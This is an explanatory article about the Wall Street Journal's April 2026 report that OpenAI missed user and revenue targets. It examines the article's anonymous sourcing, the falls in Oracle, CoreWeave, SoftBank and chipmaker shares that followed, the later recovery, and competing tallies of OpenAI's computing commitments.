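# The Wall Street Journal's April 2026 report that OpenAI missed its revenue and user targets

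## What The Wall Street Journal reported about OpenAI in April 2026

On 27 April 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had missed its own targets for users and revenue. Berber Jin, who wrote the article, also reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told other executives she worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. The next day, shares fell in several companies that sell computing power to OpenAI or have invested in it. OpenAI was then considering its first sale of shares to the public, possibly before the end of the year.

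### How OpenAI earns money, and why it buys computing power early

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a research organisation, and Altman is now its chief executive. Its main product, ChatGPT, answers questions and produces text, images and computer code. Most people use it for free. OpenAI measures ChatGPT's audience in weekly active users, the number of people who use it at least once in a given week, regardless of how much they use it.

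OpenAI earns revenue from individual subscriptions, contracts with companies that cover their employees, fees from software developers, and advertising in ChatGPT, which it began selling early in 2026. The developers pay for an API, an interface through which their own programs send requests to OpenAI's models. More than 50 million people had a subscription in March 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month*, or roughly one weekly user in eighteen. In an announcement on 31 March, OpenAI said business customers accounted for more than 40% of revenue and that it expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. OpenAI had been passing 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, its long-standing partner, as Aaron Holmes reported in April 2026 for the technology news site The Information.

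Young companies often describe their sales as annualised revenue, or run rate, which is revenue over a short recent period scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month in March equals $24 billion annualised, although the company booked far less than that over the previous twelve months. The measure can mislead when the period is short. When OpenAI announced that its advertising trial had passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks, the trial was bringing in about $8 million a month and had not collected $100 million.

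None of these figures is an internal target, which is a goal that a company sets for itself and does not publish. Outsiders usually learn of such targets from leaks. OpenAI was still private in April 2026, so outsiders could judge whether it was keeping to its plans only from what it chose to announce and what people told reporters. An initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, would partly change this, because a listed company has to publish audited accounts and report its results on a fixed schedule.

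OpenAI's costs are harder to adjust than its revenue. It needs chips and data centres to train its models and answer users, and it gets most of this computing power from other companies. The Stack reproduced OpenAI's list of its suppliers, which includes Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon's AWS, CoreWeave and Google for cloud services, and Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Broadcom for chips. *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO* (Zitron, 2026) quotes an early 2026 interview in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic, explained the difficulty. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so an AI company has to decide now how much computing it will be able to afford then. In Amodei's deliberately extreme example, Anthropic expects its revenue to keep growing tenfold a year and buys $1 trillion of computing for the end of 2027 to match. If revenue then came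 in at $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt.

Buying too little computing in advance can also be expensive. Zitron, a newsletter writer who is scathing about the finances of AI companies, also quoted The Information's reporting that OpenAI's 2025 gross profit margins were lower than it had projected, because demand was higher than expected and the company bought extra computing at the last minute, at higher prices. Zitron took this as evidence that the business cannot work, but it also explains why a company in OpenAI's position signs computing contracts early.

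OpenAI's computing commitments are the amounts it has agreed to spend, or announced it will spend, on computing power in future years. Some of this spending is binding and some is conditional. The press has not distinguished between the two, though a company can cut back a plan far more easily than it can leave a signed contract. Jin wrote that OpenAI was "on the hook" for about $600 billion, while Fortune (2026) described a plan to spend as much as $600 billion by 2030.

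### The claims in the Journal's article

Mint, an Indian business newspaper, republished Jin's article in full. The article gives a figure for only one of the missed targets: OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025. Jin cited people familiar with the goals, and noted that OpenAI had not announced the milestone by late April, which unnerved some investors. This is the best-supported claim in the article. OpenAI's own count at the end of March was a little over 900 million. In July, The Information reported, based on figures OpenAI had shared internally, that ChatGPT was about to reach one billion, seven months after the target date.

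ChatGPT also missed its revenue target for 2025, according to the same people. They linked the miss to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which grew very fast late in the year and took market share from OpenAI. The target covered only ChatGPT, so readers could not tell from Jin's article whether OpenAI as a whole had met its plan for the year.

People familiar with OpenAI's finances told Jin that in 2026 the company had missed "multiple monthly revenue targets" after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and business customers. Unlike the earlier targets, these were not limited to ChatGPT, and the rival was now Anthropic in the business market rather than Google in the consumer market. Jin did not say which months or how many, but there could be at most three, because only January, February and March were complete.

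Jin also wrote that OpenAI had struggled with defections among subscribers. These are usually measured by churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period. A company has to replace those subscribers before it can grow. With 50 million subscribers and a hypothetical churn of 5% a month, OpenAI would need 2.5 million new subscribers each month to keep the same number. Jin did not give OpenAI's churn rate or compare it with an earlier period or with a competitor's.

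The claim that drew the most attention was that Friar had told other company leaders OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Jin did not report that OpenAI had missed a payment or was about to. People familiar with the matter said the board had looked more closely at the data-centre deals in recent months and had asked why Altman was seeking still more computing power while the business was slowing. Both Friar and the board had earlier supported buying as much computing power as possible, so Jin was describing a change of mind that came after ChatGPT's growth slowed in late 2025. Jin reported that growth had slowed, but not that users or revenue had fallen.

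Friar's doubts about an IPO in 2026 were partly separate from the question of whether OpenAI could pay its bills. Jin reported that they concerned the company's internal controls (the procedures that keep its accounts reliable) and its readiness for the reporting required of public companies. Altman favoured a faster timetable.

Jin also included facts favorable to OpenAI, which short summaries of the article tended to omit. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, though some of that money was conditional and the company expected to spend all of it within three years even if it met its revenue targets. Its coding tool, Codex, was growing quickly, and its newest model, GPT-5.5, had ranked first in several industry tests.

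### What the article left out, and who its sources were

Jin gave no figure for any revenue target or revenue miss. The wording would fit a shortfall of either 2% or 20% in two months, and the difference would matter greatly for a company with large bills ahead.

Jin also did not explain what kind of targets these were. Some companies use internal targets as forecasts and build their spending on them, so a miss means the plan was wrong. Others set stretch goals to push their staff. Managers do not really expect to reach these, so a miss may not mean the plan was wrong. OpenAI had given investors at least one other revenue target, $30 billion for 2026, up from about $13 billion in 2025. Efrati (2026), in *OpenAI Recently Missed an Internal Revenue Target*, an item for The Information, pointed out that the internal miss did not mean the company would miss that one. A company that plans to more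 than double its revenue in a year can fall behind its monthly targets and still grow faster than most businesses ever do.

All the people behind the damaging claims are anonymous. Jin described them as familiar with the matter, the goals, the subscriber figures or the finances, which suggests some care about who knew what. Jin did not say how many there were, whether they worked at OpenAI or had invested in it, or what they stood to gain. Anonymous sources are normal in reporting on private companies, and an employee who leaks financial figures has good reason to stay unnamed, but readers cannot check these claims against a document. The only document the Journal reported seeing supports the company's side. It is a memo in which OpenAI argued to its investors that it had secured more computing capacity than Anthropic and that this was an advantage.

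In a joint statement, Altman and Friar called it "ridiculous" to suggest that they were divided or were pulling back from buying computing power. In the words the Journal published, they did not deny that OpenAI had missed its targets.

The Journal disclosed at the end of the article that its owner, News Corp, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI, which gives News Corp a commercial interest in OpenAI's health. If that interest influenced the coverage, it probably made the story less critical of OpenAI.

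### Which outlet reported what first

Much of the Journal's article was not new, because The Information had been reporting on the same troubles for weeks. Other coverage soon mixed the two outlets' claims together.

| Date in 2026 | Outlet | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| March | The Information | ChatGPT missed its user-growth goals |
| 5 April | The Information | Friar doubted that OpenAI would be ready for an IPO in 2026 and that its revenue growth would support its server spending |
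| 27 April | The Wall Street Journal | ChatGPT missed its 2025 revenue target, and OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 |
| 28 April | The Information | OpenAI missed a revenue goal for the first quarter |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* gives the date of the second report. The second report relied on one person who had spoken to Friar, and it described a milder worry than the Journal did. According to the passage that Zitron quoted, Friar was not yet sure whether OpenAI would need to spend so much on servers, or whether its slowing revenue growth would support the commitments. Three weeks later, the Journal's sources said she worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay. Friar may have grown more worried, or different people may have remembered different conversations. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026), citing The Information, also reported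 that Altman had left Friar out of some discussions about infrastructure and capital.

The Journal was the first to report the revenue miss. Efrati's 28 April item in The Information credits the Journal with that news and The Information's own March report with the user miss. Efrati added, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, that OpenAI had missed a revenue goal for the first quarter. This differs slightly from the Journal's claim about monthly targets, since a company can miss two monthly targets and make up the difference in the third month. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026) merged the two claims and credited the quarterly target to the Journal. Efrati's item is some corroboration that revenue was running behind plan, but it would be stronger if one could rule out that both reporters had spoken to the same person.

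Most of the other coverage does not corroborate the Journal's report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) was out by 11:15 p.m. on Monday, New York time, and Reuters' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* (2026) followed within hours. Both agencies attributed the claims to the Journal. Reuters obtained the joint statement by email but did not say it had confirmed the misses itself.

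For readers of The Information, then, the new information on 27 April was the revenue shortfall. The publication's columnist Martin Peers (2026), in *OpenAI-Wall Street Disconnect*, asked whether investors had been paying attention and called a revenue shortfall "entirely predictable" once user growth had fallen short. That slightly overstates the link, because few of ChatGPT's users pay, but slower user growth does leave fewer people to convert into subscribers or show advertisements to.

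People who accepted the Journal's facts disagreed about what they meant. Some thought OpenAI had promised suppliers more money than its revenue would let it pay. OpenAI said it had plenty of demand but lacked the computing power to serve it. Others emphasized competition from Gemini and Anthropic, and concluded that the demand was real but that customers were choosing OpenAI's rivals.

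## Which shares fell on 28 April 2026, and what the falls can show

Since OpenAI was still private, investors who believed the Journal's article sold shares in companies that do business with OpenAI. Journalists then used the falls in those shares to show how serious the news was, though the most quoted figures came from before the New York market opened.

### The falls before the opening and at the close

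| Share or index | Largest fall reported before New York opened | Change at the close | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −7.7% | −4.1% | Supplies computing power under a reported $300 billion contract |
| CoreWeave | −7.4% | −5.8% | Supplies computing power |
| SoftBank | Trades in Tokyo | Almost −10% | Shareholder, heading for a stake of about 13%, partly with borrowed money |
| Arm | −8.1% | −8.0% in late morning (not a close) | Designs chips and has OpenAI as a customer; SoftBank owns most of it |
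| Nvidia | A little over −3% | −1.6% | Sells chips to OpenAI and its suppliers; shareholder |
| AMD | More than −5% | −3.4% | Chip supplier and partner |
| Broadcom | −3.2% to −5.3% | −4.4% | Chip supplier and partner |
| Nasdaq 100 | — | About −1.5%, probably before the close | Index of large companies, several of the above among them |

Few people trade in the premarket session, before the exchange opens at 9:30 a.m., so a handful of orders can move a price a long way. Dikshit's Reuters report gave the premarket falls for Oracle, CoreWeave and Arm, and other outlets repeated them through the day. Most of the closing figures come from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Nosedives as OpenAI Is Off Target*.

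Even the premarket figures varied with the time of reporting. A Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit republished had Oracle, CoreWeave and AMD down by only about 3% before the opening. *OpenAI Report Sends Oracle, AI Stocks Spiraling* (Schaeffer's Research, 2026) reported that Oracle and CoreWeave were each down 3.2% an hour into regular trading. By mid-afternoon Oracle was down roughly 5% and CoreWeave 7%, according to Roytburg's *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Fortune, 2026). Both shares then recovered a little, so 7.7% is nearly double Oracle's actual loss for the day.

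*OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026) gives the 1.5% figure for the Nasdaq 100. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers almost every share on the same exchange, closed down 0.9%, its worst day in a month, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq, S&P 500 end lower on renewed AI growth worries*. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, lost 0.5%. The two Nasdaq indexes usually move closely together, so the 1.5% figure was probably taken earlier in the day.

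### How each company depends on OpenAI

Oracle sells business software and rents out computing power from its data centres. Its reported contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. Oracle has to build and equip the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them, and it has borrowed heavily to do so, so lenders watch OpenAI's health as closely as shareholders do. On 28 April the price of Oracle's five-year credit default swaps, which pay out if it fails to repay its debts, reached a two-week high, according to CNA's *Oracle, CoreWeave lead AI selloff on OpenAI growth concerns*. That is a modest move, and it does not suggest that lenders thought Oracle was in danger.

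CoreWeave rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips. It is much smaller than Oracle and also deep in debt, so losing one large customer would hurt it more. Several Reuters stories that day, including Dikshit's, put its contract with OpenAI at $11.9 billion and dated it to "last month". CoreWeave had announced that deal in March 2025, so someone probably copied the phrase from an April 2025 article. The amount was also out of date. The companies extended the agreement twice in 2025, and by September of that year CoreWeave put the total at about $22.4 billion. Readers who relied on the Reuters stories would have thought that CoreWeave had just taken on a new risk, and would have underestimated its size by nearly half.

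SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is exposed differently because it owns part of OpenAI. In February it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Global News' *AI stocks tumble following report over OpenAI’s growth targets* reported that SoftBank had already sold its entire $5.8 billion Nvidia holding and $4.8 billion of its T-Mobile shares to raise money.

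SoftBank paid for the new shares with debt. In March it arranged a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term financing, of up to $40 billion. The American Bazaar reported that the loan was unsecured and due in March 2027, and that SoftBank planned to repay it out of existing assets and other financing. On 1 April SoftBank borrowed $10 billion of this loan and put $10 billion into OpenAI the same day, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Two more payments of $10 billion each were to follow in July and October.

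Borrowing magnifies a shareholder's losses, because the debt stays the same when the shares lose value. If $30 billion of OpenAI shares fell by a third, SoftBank would hold $20 billion of shares against $30 billion of debt. When the Journal's article appeared, SoftBank had made the first of the three payments and was committed to the other two.

SoftBank kept borrowing after April, drawing another $10 billion for the July payment. By September it had drawn $30 billion in all and still owed $25.9 billion, which it decided to repay early, according to SoftBank's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). In the same week, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a new $11.87 billion loan, larger than the $10 billion SoftBank had sought. SoftBank's shares had fallen by as much as 13% the day before, during a wider sell-off in AI shares.

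The chipmakers are less directly exposed to OpenAI. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all have agreements to provide it with equipment or investment, and they also sell to companies that serve it, such as Oracle and CoreWeave. Nvidia's position is the best documented. *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round in March and that OpenAI made binding commitments for five gigawatts of computing power on Nvidia's systems. An earlier, better-known plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion never became a contract. If OpenAI bought fewer chips, Nvidia could sell many of the unsold ones to other customers, at least while chips were scarce. Oracle would have a harder time finding another tenant for such large data centres.

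Arm designs processors that other companies build into their chips. OpenAI is a customer, but Arm's tie to SoftBank probably matters more here. SoftBank owns most of Arm and can borrow against the shares, so a fall in Arm's share price makes SoftBank poorer and less able to raise cash.

### Why investors treat these shares as stand-ins for OpenAI

An investor who thinks OpenAI is in trouble has few direct ways to act on that view, because shares in private companies are sold only occasionally, in private sales, and outsiders cannot easily bet against them. Listed shares can be sold in seconds, so traders use the shares of OpenAI's business partners as substitutes. OpenAI has deals with dozens of companies, but according to the Bloomberg article in NDTV Profit, traders focus on six: Nvidia, SoftBank, Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave and AMD. MarketWatch's *Oracle, Nvidia and other buzzy tech stocks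 fall* (2026) called the group the "OpenAI complex".

Investors also treat OpenAI's results as a gauge of demand for AI in general, according to *Nasdaq underperforms S&P 500, Dow as AI growth worries hit tech stocks* (2026), a Reuters article published by Kitco. Bad news about one private company can therefore lower the share price of a chipmaker with hundreds of customers. Art Hogan, a market strategist at B Riley Wealth, said in the same article that technology and communication companies make up about 40% of the S&P 500, so the effect reaches ordinary index funds too.

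Bloomberg also compared two baskets of shares. Companies connected to OpenAI had risen by about 75% since the end of 2024, while a similar group tied to Alphabet, Google's parent company, had risen by more than 300%. The gap had opened mainly since the autumn of 2025, when Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude won wide praise and investors repeatedly sold shares in the OpenAI group. Doubts about OpenAI were therefore already affecting these prices before Jin's article appeared. But 75% is still a large gain for sixteen months, so the comparison shows a loss of favour relative to Google rather than a collapse. The result also depends on which companies Bloomberg put in each basket, because a group with more chipmakers would have done better over that period, whoever their customers were.

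All these substitutes are imperfect because each company has its own business. Microsoft, one of the six, owns a large stake in OpenAI, yet its shares rose 1.0% on 28 April.

### How much of Oracle's fall could the article explain?

Economists who study the effect of news on a share usually begin by removing the part of the day's move that they would have expected anyway. They use the share's beta, which measures how far it tends to move when the whole market moves by 1%. Oracle's beta in April was 1.60, according to CapEdge's *Oracle Corporation Share Price*. The S&P 500 fell by 0.49% on 28 April, so the expected fall in Oracle was:

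1.60 × 0.49% = 0.8%

Oracle's shares fell 4.1%, and the market's general weakness does not explain 3.3 percentage points of that fall. The premarket quotes imply that Oracle closed at about $173 on Monday. With 2.876 billion shares outstanding, the company was then worth roughly $498 billion, so the unexplained part of the fall was worth about $16 billion.

The $16 billion fall in Oracle's market value is a little over 5% of the $300 billion contract. That percentage understates the loss relative to what shareholders could expect to gain, because the contract figure is revenue and they keep only the profit. If Oracle earned a profit of 20% on the contract, a round number chosen for illustration, it would make $60 billion over the five years, and $16 billion would be more than a quarter of that. On the other hand, Oracle could lose much more than its expected profit if it built data centres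 with borrowed money and OpenAI then failed to pay for them. In that case, a small increase in the perceived risk would be enough to take $16 billion off the shares. The fall could therefore reflect either a large or a small change in investors' expectations, so nobody can convert it into a probability that OpenAI will default.

The $16 billion estimate also depends on which index's fall is subtracted from Oracle's. The S&P 500 contains Oracle, Nvidia and many other AI companies, so the article probably caused part of the index's fall, and subtracting that fall removes some of the article's effect. Another option is to subtract the fall in the main semiconductor index, which was 3.6% according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Oracle fell by only half a percentage point more than that, or about $2.5 billion. This would be the better estimate if chip shares fell for reasons unrelated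 to OpenAI, but it would be far too low if they fell because of OpenAI.

A 4.1% fall was not rare for Oracle. The share fell by at least that much on seven of the 59 trading days from 15 January to 10 April, or about one day in eight, according to the daily prices in Stoculator's *Oracle Corporation (ORCL) NYSE* (2026). With a share this volatile, a single day's fall is weak evidence of anything, even when a plausible cause is in that morning's newspaper.

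Oracle and CoreWeave, which depend on OpenAI as a customer, fell considerably more than Nvidia (1.6%), Amazon (0.5%) and Alphabet (0.2%). This fits a worry about OpenAI in particular. If investors had decided that demand for AI was weakening everywhere, they would have sold Nvidia, whose chips almost every AI developer uses, and the largest cloud companies heavily too. Allan Small, an investment adviser quoted by CNA, took the same view and said the news might just mean "more competition".

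The comparison has weak points too. Broadcom sells to many companies, yet its shares fell further than Oracle's. CoreWeave's shares swing more widely than Nvidia's, so they would probably have fallen further on any bad day for AI. The pattern also doesn't show which reading of the news is right. Oracle's shares would fall whether OpenAI had promised too much or had lost business to Anthropic and Google, because either would leave Oracle with a weaker customer.

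### What else was moving prices that week

AI share prices were already high when the article came out. The S&P 500, the Nasdaq Composite and Nvidia had just closed at record highs, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX's *Kurse von OpenAI-Partnern unter Druck* (2026). Semiconductor shares had gained more than 40% since January, and their index's run of 18 straight daily gains ended on Monday, before the Journal published its report. After a rise like that, many holders look for a reason to take profits.

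Arm is the clearest example of the problem. Its shares fell by 8.06% on Monday 27 April after nearly doubling since the start of the year, according to finanzen.at's *Arm-Aktie korrigiert nach spektakulärem KI-Lauf deutlich* (2026). They were down by another 8% on Tuesday morning. It would be strange to attribute the second fall entirely to OpenAI when the shares had fallen just as much before the article appeared.

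SoftBank has large holdings in both OpenAI and Arm. Arm fell in New York on Monday after the Tokyo market had closed, so Tuesday was the first chance for SoftBank's shareholders in Tokyo to respond. SoftBank's loss of almost 10%, its worst day in six months, therefore combined bad news about OpenAI with bad news about Arm. It is the biggest fall in the table, but probably one of the least reliable measures of what investors thought of the Journal's claims.

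Corning, whose products include glass and optical fibre for data centres, fell 8.9% on the same day, more than Oracle or CoreWeave. It had just reported better earnings than analysts expected, but its forecast only matched their estimates, and its shares had risen steeply beforehand. Someone who saw only the share price might have blamed OpenAI for that fall too.

Five companies that made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500 were also about to report results, with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft due on Wednesday evening and Apple on Thursday. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters that this gave investors "even more reason to take a few chips off the table". Oil rose 3.7% to almost $100 a barrel after the United Arab Emirates said it would leave OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and the Federal Reserve was about to announce its interest rate decision.

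OpenAI was in the news for two other reasons. Elon Musk, who helped found the company, was suing it and Altman. The court in Oakland had seated a jury on Monday, and opening statements were due on the day the shares fell. Also on Monday, Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated the agreement that had given Microsoft the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could now sell through Microsoft's competitors. That was probably good for OpenAI's sales, but its effect on the listed companies is harder to guess. It may have contributed to Microsoft's rise that day.

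Some professional investors thought the sellers had overreacted. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities told Estrada that Wedbush would be "buyers of Oracle and other names impacted today". Roytburg reported that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, which owned a stake in OpenAI, accepted that the Journal's story was true but called the reaction "over-analyzing".

### Whether the losses lasted

Oracle's fall on 28 April was part of a six-session decline that followed a steep rise. The share rose from $138 on 10 April to about $188 on 22 April, a gain of more than a third in eight trading sessions. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Is Bullish on Oracle, But Investors Aren’t Buying It* (2026) reported that it then fell for six sessions in a row, losing 14% by the close on 30 April, and linked the decline to doubts about OpenAI. But Oracle had already dropped to $173 by the end of the third session, before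 the Journal published its report, so slightly more than half of the six-day loss preceded the report.

Oracle's shares recovered quickly. They rose 6.5% on 1 May to close at $171.83, according to Barchart, within about 1% of their price before the article. Trading Economics' *Oracle Stock Price Hits 15-week High* (2026) recorded a price of $189 on 6 May, the highest since January. By mid-May the shares were at about $193. An investor who followed Ives and bought at the close on 28 April would have been up 14% by 6 May.

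CoreWeave shares were back at about $112 on 22 June, even after falling 5% that day, according to *CoreWeave Sinks 5%, Nebius Dips as AI Cloud Stocks Sell the News* (Moadel, 2026). That was almost exactly their price just before the Journal's article.

The April falls cannot show that investors lastingly lowered their view of OpenAI's suppliers, because within two weeks the best-documented of those suppliers was worth more than before the falls. The recovery does not prove that the article was wrong or that selling was foolish, however. The large technology companies published their results in between, and good news about AI spending can raise Oracle's shares even if OpenAI's problems are unchanged.

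Much larger falls came on 4 December 2026, after the Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled and was nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. CoreWeave lost 12.2%, Oracle 9.4%, AMD 8.0%, and Broadcom and Nvidia 7.8% each, according to the closing prices in *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026), while the Nasdaq 100 fell by 2.6%. With the same beta as before, the market's fall leaves about 7% of Oracle's loss unexplained, twice as much as in April. Anthropic, by then a listed company, rose by 4.1%, which suggests that some investors were switching from one AI developer to another. But Semafor also reported that day that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and senators had questioned its chief executive the day before about the suspected diversion of its chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue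 worries* (2026). Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, put Nvidia first and OpenAI second. Nvidia was down 3.7% before the market opened, when coverage of its fall centred on OpenAI, so the filing may account for much of the rest of its fall. Oracle closed at $97.52, about 41% below its close on 28 April.

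## The view that OpenAI has promised more than it can pay

The most pessimistic reading of the Journal's article starts from OpenAI's contracts. The company has agreed to pay Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and others large sums for years, and its revenue has to grow very quickly to cover them. Harrison Rolfes (2026) gave a full version of this argument in *OpenAI*, a note for the private-markets research firm PitchBook, on the day the shares fell. He wrote that OpenAI has fixed payments but variable revenue, which is manageable while growth accelerates and "existential when it does not". Friar's reported worry was milder, since it applied only if revenue grew too slowly.

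### Why a small shortfall could matter

Rolfes's main example is Oracle, which is due to receive $60 billion a year from OpenAI starting in 2027. PitchBook projected that OpenAI's net revenue that year would be $53 billion, $7 billion less than the Oracle payment alone. If revenue came in 10% lower, at $47.7 billion, the gap would grow by about three-quarters, to $12.3 billion. Neither gap includes what OpenAI would pay other suppliers and its employees.

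The example probably overstates the 2027 bill. Rolfes took the list of obligations from the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, who had added them up in November 2025. Tunguz assumed that OpenAI would pay Oracle only $25 billion in 2027, while the data centres were still coming into use, and $60 billion a year from 2028. Oracle's then chief executive had said the $60 billion a year would start in the company's 2028 financial year, which begins in June 2027. Even if OpenAI paid the full rate from the first day, it would pay $35 billion in the last seven months of 2027, or two-thirds of PitchBook's revenue estimate.

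Five weeks later, in June, *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) gave a much slower schedule, with OpenAI's committed computing costs at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. The 2027 figure covered all suppliers, though in April the figure for Oracle alone had been $60 billion. Rolfes gave no reason for the change.

The June note still projected that OpenAI's bills would exceed its revenue, but in 2028, with $80 billion due for computing against revenue of about $62 billion. That comparison seems to mix two years. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), which relayed OpenAI's February projections from The Information, gives $62 billion as the revenue forecast for 2027. The $35 billion in commitments due that year would take a little over half of that revenue.

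OpenAI's own five-year plan is a better test, because it covers all the suppliers and all the other costs. The Financial Times saw a version from July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026), OpenAI expected $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure, and $262 billion of other spending:

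$840 billion − $856 billion − $262 billion = −$278 billion

So OpenAI planned to spend slightly more on computing than it would earn from all its customers. If revenue fell 10% short over the five years and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would take in $84 billion less and its cash burn would rise by 30%, to $362 billion. But cutting its computing bill by 10% would save $86 billion, enough to offset the lost revenue. Rolfes's argument therefore depends less on the size of the April miss than on whether OpenAI can reduce what it owes.

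Faster growth would not automatically solve the problem either, because OpenAI needs more computing power to serve more customers. Its gross margin in 2025 was 33%, so 67 cents of every dollar of revenue went on running the models for users. In the June note, Rolfes calculated that OpenAI would need a margin of 54% to break even on revenue of $30 billion, or 42% on revenue of $100 billion. At 33%, it would not break even at any level of revenue Rolfes thought likely. The Decoder reported that OpenAI expected margins of 52% to 67% in the coming years. Its plan therefore depends on each answer becoming much cheaper to produce, as well as on more people paying.

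Tunguz estimated the revenue OpenAI would need to keep its promises. The estimate treats all computing as a cost of serving customers and divides the computing bill by one minus the gross margin. Tunguz put the 2030 bill at $295 billion and the margin at 70%, which gives $983 billion. OpenAI's July forecast for that year was $350 billion. The method overstates the revenue needed, because much of OpenAI's computing goes into training new models and does not rise with each sale. In the February projections, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training.

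### How much has OpenAI promised?

Commentators have used at least eight different totals for OpenAI's commitments. Most of them are compatible once the periods and contents are separated.

| Total | Origin | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Altman, 2025 | Eight years | The cost of 30 gigawatts of capacity, including plans |
| $1.25 trillion | Sum of PitchBook's chart, April 2026 | None given | Agreements with seven suppliers, some of them estimates |
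| $1.15 trillion | Tunguz, November 2025; PitchBook's text, April 2026 | 2025–2035 | The same seven suppliers, with a smaller Amazon contract |
| $856 billion | OpenAI presentation, July 2026 | 2026–2030 | Planned spending on computing and infrastructure |
| About $750 billion | OpenAI projection, July 2026 | To 2030 | Planned spending on computing |
| $730 billion | Supplier filings and company announcements, November 2026 | Life of each contract | Signed contracts at their maximum value |
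| $665 billion | OpenAI's accounts, 31 March 2026 | Not reported | Purchase commitments, mostly for computing |
| About $600 billion | OpenAI to investors, February 2026 | To 2030 | Planned spending on computing |

The $1.4 trillion figure is the loosest of these. Altman gave it as the cost of developing 30 gigawatts of computing, enough to power about 25 million American homes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI signs $12.9 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras* (2026). *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* describes it as a commitment over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion by 2030. CNBC's sources said the new plan tied spending more directly to expected revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*.

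Part of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion comes from ending the count sooner. In Tunguz's schedule, for instance, OpenAI pays only about $650 billion of the $1.15 trillion by the end of 2030, and the remaining $500 billion falls due later. Tunguz called the schedule "just a guess" and gave its estimates an error margin of 30% to 50%, so it shows only roughly how much difference the end date makes.

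PitchBook's two totals differ because OpenAI's contract with Amazon's cloud business grew. Tunguz counted the original $38 billion. In February 2026 the companies added another $100 billion over eight years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). The bars in Rolfes's chart include the addition and sum to $1.25 trillion, but the text still uses Tunguz's total of $1.15 trillion. The June note gives a total of about $1.2 trillion, with the caveat that the figures overlap.

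The gap between PitchBook's total and OpenAI's signed contracts is larger. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI in November, using suppliers' filings and company announcements. AIStockWire did not publish the full breakdown by supplier, but its subtotals match the known contract values exactly if Cerebras, a chipmaker that also sells cloud computing, accounts for $20 billion.

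| Supplier | PitchBook's chart, April | Signed contracts, November (split partly inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $138 billion |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | $22.4 billion |
| Cerebras | — | $20 billion |
| Broadcom | $350 billion | — |
| Nvidia | $100 billion | — |
| AMD | $90 billion | — |
| Total | $1,250.4 billion | $730.4 billion |

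Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD account for $540 billion of PitchBook's total, but OpenAI is not obliged to pay any of those amounts. Broadcom and OpenAI never disclosed a price, and Tunguz arrived at $350 billion by multiplying 10 gigawatts by an industry average of $35 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's $100 billion was the amount it might invest in OpenAI under the plan that never became a contract. AMD's $90 billion is the revenue it could earn if OpenAI bought all six gigawatts of chips in their agreement. In return, AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

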